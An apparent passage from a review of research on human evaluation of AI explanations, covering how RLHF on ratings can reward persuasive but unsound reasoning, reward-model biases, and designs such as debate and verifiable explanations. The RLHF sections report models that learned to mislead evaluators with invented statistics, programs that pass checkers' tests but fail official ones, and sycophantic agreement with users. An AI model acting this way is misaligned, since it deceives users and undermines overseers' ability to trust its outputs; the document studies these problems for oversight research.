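People catch some faults. They relied less on answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, found false headlines less believable when the argument was invalid, and rated fallacious comments below sound ones. Knowing the subject also helps. People who knew something about drinking doubted the app that got the alcohol limit backwards. In each case, readers could see the fault in the text or compare the text with something they already knew.

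However, raters who notice a fault may still accept the answer. Sun and colleagues' participants, for example, still accepted most of the answers that came with flawed reasoning, perhaps because they had no better answer. Detection looks strongest in the fallacy experiment, where participants judged the logic itself, and weaker in experiments where they judged whether the answer was right.

Raters may be able to judge reasoning better than they usually do. A direct test would give all raters the same flawed explanations and ask half of them to judge the reasoning before the answer. If that half rejected more wrong answers, the other half must have been able to spot the flaws but failed to do so. If both groups did equally well, it would be more likely that raters lack the knowledge to spot the flaws, or are reluctant to abandon an answer without having a better one.

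#### Expertise

Expertise helps most when it gives the reader an independent answer. The trivia players often had one before they saw the AI's, and some people in the experiment by Palod and colleagues already knew the solution. General knowledge of a field protects readers less reliably, because even an expert may be unable to check the details of an unfamiliar case.

Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on an experiment in which primary care doctors and laypeople judged images of skin with help from an AI. Explanations did not make the doctors more accurate, but they did make the doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. This helps because doctors who know when they are unsure can ask for a second opinion.

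*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the innovation-screening paper, found that explanations made people follow the AI more often on subjective criteria, by about 12 percentage points, and that experts and non-experts responded alike. Experts may have no clear answer of their own to compare with the AI's when they judge whether an idea is promising.

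How knowledgeable people feel is a poor guide to whether they can resist a deceptive explanation. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation (p = 0.02). But they rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, so a persuasive one may have made them feel better informed. People who did better on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether someone stops to question an intuitive answer, were not detectably harder to deceive.

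#### Time

People may not spend long enough on an explanation to find its faults. The explanations in Kim and colleagues' study were up to 180 words long, and most people take about 45 seconds to read that many words. Yet adding an explanation lengthened the average task by only 2 to 10 seconds. Participants must have skimmed the explanations or spent less time thinking about the question themselves, and either would make them more likely to miss an error.

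Giving raters more time would not necessarily help them tell sound reasons from unsound ones. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the innovation study, links deeper engagement to greater agreement with the AI's rejections on subjective criteria. Reading a one-sided case closely can make it more convincing if the reader has no evidence from the other side. Time is more likely to help when raters use it to check the facts, or when the flaw is visible in the text.

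#### Incentives

Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same $3.75, so participants earned nothing extra for catching an error. The trivia players competed for points and prizes and did much better, but they were also experts who worked in teams and committed to an answer first, so their results don't isolate the effect of the incentives. The effort of checking matters too. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* points out that people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task itself.

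Money can even give people a reason not to read an explanation. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers and could choose whether to see why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another. They skipped the explanation most often when their bonus depended on borrowers repaying. The explanation could have revealed that race or gender had influenced the rating, and not knowing this can make people feel less guilty about following a profitable recommendation. The participants who skipped the explanation were avoiding the AI's reasons rather than failing to detect unsound ones.

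## What training on human ratings does to explanations

Raters miss many faults in explanations, and developers use ratings like theirs to train models. If raters reward reasons that only seem good, training can lead models to give more of them. The evidence that this happens in ordinary training is mixed.

### How RLHF works

RLHF starts with people comparing outputs. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes one such comparison on the public website Chatbot Arena, where a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The votes produce a leaderboard, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that preference data are also invaluable for RLHF.

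Developers then train a reward model, a separate model that gives each output a score r, until its scores predict people's choices. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, uses only the gap between two scores:

P(people prefer B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If B scores one point higher, it is 73%.

Finally, developers train the language model to write outputs that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends looking at style to understand what this training changes. Given a question about the president, a model without it may continue with a fragment of a news article, while a trained model answers directly.

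### A worked example

Suppose a rating is the sum of two parts, one for how sound an explanation is and one for everything else that makes it persuasive. A model can give two explanations of why the platypus lays eggs. The scores below are invented.

| Explanation | Soundness | Persuasive part | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a monotreme, and monotremes lay eggs. | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| It descends from birds, as its bill shows, and birds lay eggs. | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

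Raters in this example value soundness, but they can picture a platypus's bill, and few of them know what a monotreme is. The explanation that calls the platypus a bird scores half a point higher than the one that calls it a monotreme, so raters prefer it 62% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal case, in which training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty. From their result, the odds of the model writing explanation B rather than A change as follows:

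new odds = old odds × e^(β × (r(B) − r(A)))

Here β measures how strongly training favours high scores. A model that gave the bird explanation 20% of the time before training gives it 29% of the time afterwards if β is 1, 65% if β is 4 and 93% if β is 8. With strong training, the model therefore gives this explanation nearly every time, even though raters only mildly prefer it.

Under the same formula, training can also nearly eliminate unsound explanations. If the two explanations were equally persuasive, the monotreme one would score two points more, and a β of 4 would reduce the bird explanation from 20% to less than 0.01%. The result also depends on how often the model gave the bird explanation before training. If it did so once in a thousand replies, it would still do so less than 1% of the time after training with a β of 4.

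Developers can also use a reward model without further training by generating several drafts and keeping the one with the highest score. With ten drafts, there is an 89% chance that at least one contains the bird explanation, in which case a draft containing it scores highest and is kept.

### A direct test

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this happens with real evaluators. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task.

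Two reward models scored the answers about the passages. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments for this kind of question, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest official tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

The evaluators were 35 freelancers experienced in reading and question-answering tasks and 10 students who could program in Python. They had three minutes for each passage question and ten minutes for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. The table shows what changed after RLHF.

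| Task and source of reward | Approval of outputs | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly changed. The researchers calculated the false acceptance rate using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase in that rate.

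These figures also suggest that evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more generous. If about half of the passage answers were right throughout, the changes in approval and errors imply that the additional approval went almost entirely to wrong answers. Acceptance of right answers would have risen by only about 2 points with the Chatbot Arena reward and fallen by about 10 with the task-specific one.

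The evaluators also put no less effort into judging output produced after RLHF. They used the full three minutes for passages from both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540 before).

Wen and colleagues report that before RLHF, a model might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other, which evaluators noticed. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer about open-access publishing because of statistics the model had made up. The models' programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs now often passed. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, compared with 58.3%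 for the program written before RLHF.

#### Problems with the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the models lacked information they needed. The reward models scored arguments about a story without being given the story. The language model was given only the beginning, and when the researchers used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, about 86% to 88% did not contain enough information to determine the answer. Under these conditions, a model can learn to argue well even though it can't learn to answer correctly. Roughly a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

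The critics then repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes as the source of reward. They used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed at about 50% in the original. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain with the other two rewards.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but one of their own tests contradicts this. When they shortened the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The change of model or the added reasoning must also have made a difference.

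The human results still stand for the models that Wen and colleagues trained, because the evaluators had the passage in front of them. But it is unclear whether ordinary training would produce such models. The experiment most closely resembles cases where raters can't check the answer, as when high-school graduates judged engineering exam solutions for Palod and colleagues. When the reward model can see the evidence, learning the right answer may be the easier way to score well. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

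### Length, confidence and agreement

Several things besides correctness can raise an answer's rating, and researchers identified three of the main ones in 2023. Wen and colleagues cite work by Tom Hosking and others as evidence that people approve flawed answers when the tone is assertive. They also describe a model that Prasann Singhal and others trained with a reward learned from votes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The model's answers became longer and worse. According to Shapira and colleagues, Mrinank Sharma and others found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even when the analysis accounted for truthfulness and other qualities.

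Developers have since tried to correct some of these biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four at or near the top of a standard ranking and an older one for comparison.

The test for length bias used school-level arithmetic problems. It compared how strongly each model preferred a right answer to a wrong one when the right answer was short (about 170 words) and when it was padded (about 480 words). The older model favoured padded answers. Several newer models had the opposite bias and could prefer a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

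Models that score answers are still biased towards confidence. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers, all five models they tested preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a language model on such scores rewards it for leaving out expressions of uncertainty, even though Steyvers and colleagues' simulation suggested that people judge answers better when the wording matches the model's confidence.

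The bias towards agreeing with users has proved the hardest to correct. Fein and colleagues took questions that reward models could already answer and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. When they tried to remove this tendency by editing the models' internal representations, the models also agreed less with users who were right. The same technique reduced the biases about length and hedging with little loss elsewhere.

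These tests used short questions with known answers. A reward model's bias could come from the people whose choices it was trained on, but it could also come from the language model it was built on or the way developers selected the data.

#### How often agreement wins

Shapira and colleagues measured how often a reward model scores agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. For each question with a mistaken belief attached, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of questions.

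On most questions, the reward was higher for correcting a mistaken user than for agreeing. As the number of drafts grew, choosing the best-scoring one produced less agreement on those questions and more on the questions where agreement scored higher. Whether training makes a model more agreeable overall depends on the balance between these two kinds of question. In the one reported comparison, a model agreed with mistaken users more often after RLHF than before.

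They also suggest that the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the replies, as on Chatbot Arena. Someone who believes that the platypus bears live young may choose the reply that matches that belief. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be easy to test by asking other people to rate the same pairs.

Correcting one bias can strengthen another. In the worked example, suppose 2 of the bird explanation's 3.5 persuasive points came from length. If developers subtracted those points, training could still raise the score through a more confident tone or more agreement with the user. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) identifies these two features as the most likely to increase when developers penalise length.

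### Leaderboards that adjust for style

Leaderboards based on human votes have the same problem as reward models. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the Arena leaderboard has adjusted for style by default since May 2025. The method adds four features to the Bradley–Terry formula: the answer's length and its numbers of headings, list items and bold passages. A model's rating then estimates how often the model would win if the two answers did not differ in these features.

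Estimates of the relationship between length and winning vary. A positive number means that longer answers win more often. Arena's published figure from 2024 was 0.249. *RSI Arena* collected its own votes in two stages and found 0.169 in one, with a margin of error that includes zero, and 0.394 in the other.

None of the four features in the leaderboard's style adjustment measures tone, so a confident or flattering answer keeps its advantage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which reports that the model shared first place on the adjusted leaderboard in January 2025, nevertheless describes style as including tone.

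It may also remove some deserved credit, because an answer can be longer when it contains an extra sound reason, and votes alone can't show whether people liked the reason or the length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) makes this point about an earlier analysis of Arena's votes. In its own study of about 137,000 votes on a French site, bold text and varied vocabulary were the features most consistently associated with winning. Bold text adds no reasons, though it may help readers find the important ones. Varied vocabulary could reflect either better content or more polished prose.

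Companies can benefit from voters' tastes without training on the votes. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts a finding from *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some providers privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best-scoring one. This is the same process as keeping the best of ten drafts, but applied to whole models.

### Error verifiability during training

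Zhu and colleagues examined whether training changes how well explanations help raters judge answers. They compared four stages of two small open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B. The first stage is the base model, which has learned only to predict text. The second follows supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers. The third follows preference optimisation, which trains it directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The fourth is the released version. The raters were three other language models.

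The table shows Tulu3.1-8B's accuracy and balanced error verifiability (where guessing scores 0.5) on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. The last column covers only wrong answers that the rater accepted without the explanation, and gives the share that the rater rejected after reading it.

| Stage | Accuracy | Balanced error verifiability | Fooling errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
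| Base | 0.324 | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.659 | 0.854 | 0.717 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.602 |
| Released version | 0.882 | 0.839 | 0.656 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that accuracy improved greatly while verifiability stagnated, and that preference optimisation made errors harder to detect by making every explanation more fluent. Their full results fit the second claim better than the first. For both models, verifiability was higher in the released version than in the base version on all four question sets, and most of the gain usually came from supervised fine-tuning. Verifiability fell after preference optimisation only on GSM8K.

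On average across the two models and four sets of questions, preference optimisation raised the raters' acceptance of right answers from about 69% to 76%, and of wrong answers from about 27% to 31%. Both rates rose in all eight combinations of model and question set. The explanations thus became more persuasive whether or not the answer was right, as one would expect if the training data rewarded persuasive writing. But acceptance of right answers usually rose more, so the explanations also became slightly more informative on average.

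The drop from 0.717 to 0.602 is less certain than the overall pattern. In three of the paper's tables, the released Tulu model scores 0.656, 0.506 and 0.424 for the same component on the same problems. Variation that large between runs or samples could easily produce the 0.115 drop.

Each stage also produced its own answers. As a model improves, its remaining errors are probably on harder problems, so raters may miss more of them even if the explanations are no more misleading. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing errors on the same questions.

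#### Stronger models

The same difficulty affects Zhu and colleagues' comparison of seven models. DeepSeek-V3 answered 95.9% of GSM8K problems correctly, but when raters saw its explanations, they caught only 7% of the errors they had missed without them. Llama3.1-8B answered 77.9% correctly, and raters caught 60% of the errors they had previously missed. Zhu and colleagues infer that more capable models write more convincing explanations for wrong answers.

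That may be true, but a model with 96% accuracy gets only about eight of 200 problems wrong, and those eight are likely to be hard or ambiguous. The raters were also relatively cheap models, such as GPT-4.1-mini, which may have been unable to solve problems that a stronger model got wrong. On competition-level mathematics, Llama4-Maverick had high accuracy (90.3%) and the highest verifiability of the seven models (0.833), so strong models don't always score low on verifiability.

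A better comparison would give raters explanations from a weak model and a strong model for the same wrong answer to the same question. It would also need human raters, since the language models' ratings agreed only moderately with people's.

### Checkable rewards and expert raters

Developers don't need human ratings when a computer can check the result. In mathematics and programming, they can reward a model for reaching the known answer or passing a set of tests. Persuasive writing can't change the result of these checks, so the pressure described in the worked example no longer affects how the answer is judged. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a reward of this kind favours wrong outputs, someone has specified the check badly.

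An automatic check protects people only against the errors it covers. The programming reward in Wen and colleagues' experiment was fully automatic, but it used only two easy tests, and after training, people accepted the model's wrong programs more often.

Most checks of this kind also don't assess the explanation. Both explanations for why the platypus lays eggs end in the right answer, so a reward for correct answers would give the model no incentive to choose either the more persuasive one or the sound one. This could help explain why checkers of olympiad solutions found so many right answers with faulty reasoning. A proof checker verifies every step, but someone has to write the argument in a formal language first.

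Expert raters can help where no automatic check exists, because they give soundness more weight. If raters in the worked example knew enough zoology to count soundness twice, the monotreme explanation would score 5 and the bird explanation 3.5. The raters would then prefer the monotreme explanation, which is sound, 82% of the time, and training would make the bird explanation rarer.

Time matters as well as expertise. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were experienced readers and programmers, but they worked to short deadlines and became easier to mislead. The correct answers to the passage questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Judgements of that quality are too expensive to collect for every output in training, so developers use quicker ones and train reward models to imitate them.

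Human ratings still matter most where there is no answer key, as with moral advice, medical reassurance or choosing between two explanations of the same fact. They also matter when companies learn from user feedback. Chandna and colleagues accept that production systems have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to optimising for user feedback, which they distinguish from the judgements of paid annotators. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. A user who rates a reply usually wants help with a problem and has no correct answer to compare it with, so an explanation that is pleasant to read can earn a high rating before anyone discovers that it is wrong.

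## Ways of presenting reasons that expose errors

An explanation makes an answer easier to judge only if checking the explanation takes less work than solving the problem. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether 8,633 is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. If the chatbot replies "No, it equals 89 × 97", the reader can check the answer with one multiplication. Without those factors, the reader would have to divide 8,633 by one prime after another, reaching 89 on the 24th attempt. If the chatbot had wrongly said that 8,633 is prime and added a fluent paragraph about prime numbers, the reader would still have to do all those divisions to find the error.

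### The cost of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed this, and counted a task as a success only if a person and an AI together did better than either would alone. All five tasks where the explanation allowed verification were successes. Only three of the other 24 were, and in those three, people also succeeded when they saw just the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

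Fok and Weld used judgement in the sorting, and they presumably knew the results when they did it. They counted written reasons as letting people verify answers to trivia questions but not answers to logic problems, though one could argue the opposite.

If people can verify answers, even a poor AI can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels images correctly 10% of the time, and a person who is right 80% of the time and can always tell when the AI is right. The person accepts the AI's answer in the 10% of cases where it is right and solves the rest alone, and so is right 82% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

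Some explanations can confirm an answer but not refute it. A valid path through a maze proves that a route exists, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, a reader who knows that the platypus doesn't descend from birds can dismiss an explanation based on that ancestry, but still has to find out whether the platypus lays eggs. Other questions have no quick check. For example, reading the reasons for a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend doesn't show whether the prediction is correct.

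Fok and Weld also argue that verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single decision. Someone can check a chatbot's claim that 89 and 97 are factors of 8,633 by multiplying them, whether the chatbot found them by division or reproduced them from its training data.

#### Mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. Some saw only the exit the AI recommended, and others also saw its route highlighted. The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares wide.

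Highlighting made no detectable difference in the small and medium mazes. In the large ones, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the route was highlighted. Following a highlighted line saves much more work in a maze with 2,500 squares than in one that people can solve at a glance.

The researchers also gave some people the same route as written directions ("left, up, right"), so they had to match each word to a square. In medium and large mazes, these people accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as people who saw no explanation.

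In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue from the point where it went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. But a system that can detect its own illegal step could also correct its answer, so real systems will rarely be able to mark their errors this clearly.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for each correct maze was $0.50 than when it was $0.01. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right.

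Everyone knows that a path can't go through a wall, so these participants needed no expertise. Highlighting a step in a chemistry solution would help much less if the reader didn't know which steps are chemically valid.

### Rewriting the explanation

Zhu and colleagues tested whether rewriting a finished explanation could make errors easier to see without changing the answer. They tried numbered steps, formal prose and a shorter version.

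Two other methods added information to the explanation. In one, a model compared the explanation with alternative responses to the same question, then rewrote it to show where they disagreed and which steps were doubtful. In the other, used only for factual questions, the model split the explanation into separate claims. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim, and the rewritten text included a visible note after any that was wrong or impossible to verify.

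The table shows how much each method changed balanced error verifiability, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Each range covers explanations from three small models. MMLU contains exam questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Rewriting method | School arithmetic | Competition mathematics | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | −0.047 to −0.017 | −0.010 to +0.030 | +0.002 to +0.037 | −0.014 to +0.022 |
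| Formal prose | −0.040 to −0.015 | −0.003 to +0.028 | +0.009 to +0.029 | −0.011 to +0.009 |
| Shorter text | −0.080 to −0.058 | −0.017 to +0.020 | 0.000 to +0.043 | −0.011 to +0.026 |
| Disagreements marked | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.024 to +0.061 | 0.000 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
| Claims checked | Not tested | Not tested | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

The style changes did not help consistently, and all of them made errors in school arithmetic harder to judge. Marking disagreements helped in mathematics with all three models, but not reliably with factual questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model can find inconsistencies in a calculation but can't check a factual claim without knowing the fact. Comparing alternative responses doesn't expose a misconception that all of them repeat.

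Part of the gain in mathematics came from making raters more suspicious. When disagreements were marked in Llama3.1-8B's solutions to competition problems, raters rejected wrong answers about 11 percentage points more often, but they also accepted right ones about 3 points less often. This small drop, which appears in the detailed results, conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' statement that marking disagreements did not make right answers harder to recognise. The change is still an improvement if both kinds of mistake matter equally.

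Checked claims helped with all three models on both sets of factual questions. However, a rater who sees "this claim is incorrect" can accept the note without understanding the reasoning, so the method partly replaces trust in one model with trust in another. A note can also mislead when the answer is right but a reason given for it is wrong. If the note corrects the claim that the platypus descends from birds, a rater may wrongly conclude that the platypus doesn't lay eggs. And anyone with access to the stronger model could ask it the original question instead.

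Language models did all the rating in these tests, so how much people would benefit is uncertain. A person may find a text full of notes tiring, or stop reading the notes.

#### Hedged wording

Zhu and colleagues also reworded the explanations in which a model had least confidence, so that they expressed doubt. They measured confidence in three ways and varied the share of explanations they reworded from none to all. In most cases, rewording all of the explanations or none of them worked best, and the gain was usually below 0.02. If the confidence measures had picked out the errors well, rewording only the explanations with the lowest confidence should have worked best.

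Matching the wording to the model's confidence did help people in Steyvers and colleagues' simulation. The results may differ because the confidence scores in that study separated right from wrong answers fairly well. The type of rater may also matter, since a hedge may have less effect on a language model reading a full solution than on a person who can't follow the solution.

### Interactive layouts

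Changing the layout can make the same reasoning easier to check. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 university students solutions to school-level arithmetic problems in one of four layouts. One was ordinary text. The other three had buttons for moving through the solution, and showed it as highlighted steps, simple computer code or a diagram with arrows between the quantities. Students said whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

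| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error, so a student who rejected everything would have judged 90% correctly and beaten every group in the table. The first column therefore can't distinguish students who were good at spotting errors from those who were merely suspicious. The second column is better evidence, because it is hard to guess which of a solution's four to seven steps is wrong. All three interactive layouts did significantly better than ordinary text on this measure.

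Individual layouts did not differ significantly in time. The paper reports the same test statistic for judging solutions, finding the wrong step, and time, which is very unlikely to be correct for all three. The pairwise comparisons of layouts have their own statistics and don't depend on that figure.

It is unclear which feature helped. The interactive layouts also summarised the problem, gave each quantity a matching colour and kept the question in view. A summary can make it easier to notice that a solution has used the wrong number, even without buttons. Plain step-by-step text can be enough for short solutions, since it did very well in Lim and colleagues' experiment.

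These students could also have solved the problems themselves. A diagram shows where each number came from, but someone who doesn't know the formula can't tell whether the arrow between two numbers is justified.

### Evidence beside the verdict

For factual questions, a reader may need to see a document. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, although most people never clicked on one. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach in *Show me the evidence*. They showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents that opened in the same window. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

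One group saw no further explanation, another saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of what had raised or lowered the AI's confidence. In the table, d' and c are calculated from the other two columns.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
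| Of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

People distinguished right from wrong verdicts fairly well in every group, and the explanations made no detectable difference. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Those without an explanation opened the documents more often than the others. Written explanations may have been enough for some readers, but they also led people to look less at the evidence that would have let them check the verdicts.

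Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. The stated certainty may have contributed, because people used verdicts more often when it was high. The experiment also included only four wrong verdicts, and "do more research" is an easy choice when it has no downside. In everyday use, research takes time, so people may accept more verdicts.

People can also see evidence without being able to assess it. Warren and colleagues left out the sources' names and told participants that all the documents were reasonably reliable. Some participants looked for other signs of quality and put more trust in documents with statistics. A model could gain such readers' trust by inventing statistics, as in Wen and colleagues' example about open-access publishing.

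### Arguments on both sides

An opponent can make an explanation easier to check by pointing out where to look. A reader told that the platypus can't lay eggs because it is a mammal may see no error. An opponent could point out that monotremes are mammals that lay eggs, which the reader can look up.

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted wrong answers less often when they saw reasons for and against an answer than when they saw a one-sided explanation. One model wrote both sides, and neither could respond to the other. In a debate, by contrast, two AI systems defend opposing answers over several rounds, and a judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time. The adviser's case is much like a one-sided post-hoc explanation, except that the judge can ask questions.

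#### Access to evidence

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises early experiments on debate, whose results depended on whether the debaters knew more than the judge. In 2023, Michael and others found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Khan and others found that judges in this kind of experiment did better when the debaters were more persuasive. But when the debaters had no extra information, Kenton and others found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

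A persuasive opponent can help the judge when there is evidence to find, because the debater defending the right answer usually has more of it to quote. If neither debater has evidence the judge can check, the judge has to choose the one who sounds better, as when one says that monotremes lay eggs and the other denies it.

#### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block particles less well than surgical ones, before and after an exchange with GPT-4o. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. The advantage of debate was clear among people with mainstream views, but among the sceptics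 it could be due to chance.

The single adviser could do a lot of harm when it was wrong.

| Judge's first answer | Adviser argued for | Judges who were right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 18.9% |

About half of the judges who started with the right answer abandoned it when the adviser argued against it. Debate helped mainly by preventing such switches. Depending on their initial confidence, 12% to 20% of judges abandoned a right answer after a debate, compared with 27% to 41% after hearing a single adviser. Debate was not detectably better at correcting judges who started with a wrong answer.

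An opponent can also talk people out of a right answer they would have given after hearing only a right adviser. Whether debate is worth this risk depends on how often the AI is right. Across the rows of the table, judges ended up right about 84% of the time with a right adviser and 37% with a wrong one. If people reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 79% of the time, compared with 70.1% after a debate. A single adviser and a debate would give equal accuracy if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. Debate therefore looks most useful when the AI is often wrong, or when a wrong answer would do more harm than a missed right one.

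The participants also spent about 11 minutes on each claim, which is far longer than most people spend on a chatbot's answer.

#### Unfamiliar scientific topics

Carro and colleagues ran a newer test with 507 people across five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life, and each participant read one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, whereas it went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

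The people who read debates started well below the 50% that guessing would give, so they had more room to improve. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people. At that size, the gap of about 9 points between the final scores could easily be due to chance, and 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The result supports using debate to change mistaken first impressions, but it is weaker evidence that people can judge an unfamiliar question well after reading a debate.

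Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite significant. These mixed results are another reason to be cautious about the rewriting methods, which only language models have rated.

### Answering first

Another approach is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Researchers call methods like this "cognitive forcing" because they make people think about the problem before they can accept the AI's answer. A milder version is to wait briefly before showing the explanation.

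According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, Buçinca and others found in 2021 that cognitive forcing made people accept fewer wrong recommendations, but also fewer right ones. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Zhu and colleagues cite work, including a 2025 study by Bo and others, in which such measures reduced overreliance without making reliance more appropriate overall.

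The harm from rejecting right answers can outweigh the benefit of rejecting wrong ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose cognitive forcing lowers acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 45% and of right answers from 90% to 80%. If 80 of an AI's 100 answers are right, people will reject three more wrong answers and eight more right ones. The change would help overall only if more than 40% of the answers were wrong, or if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

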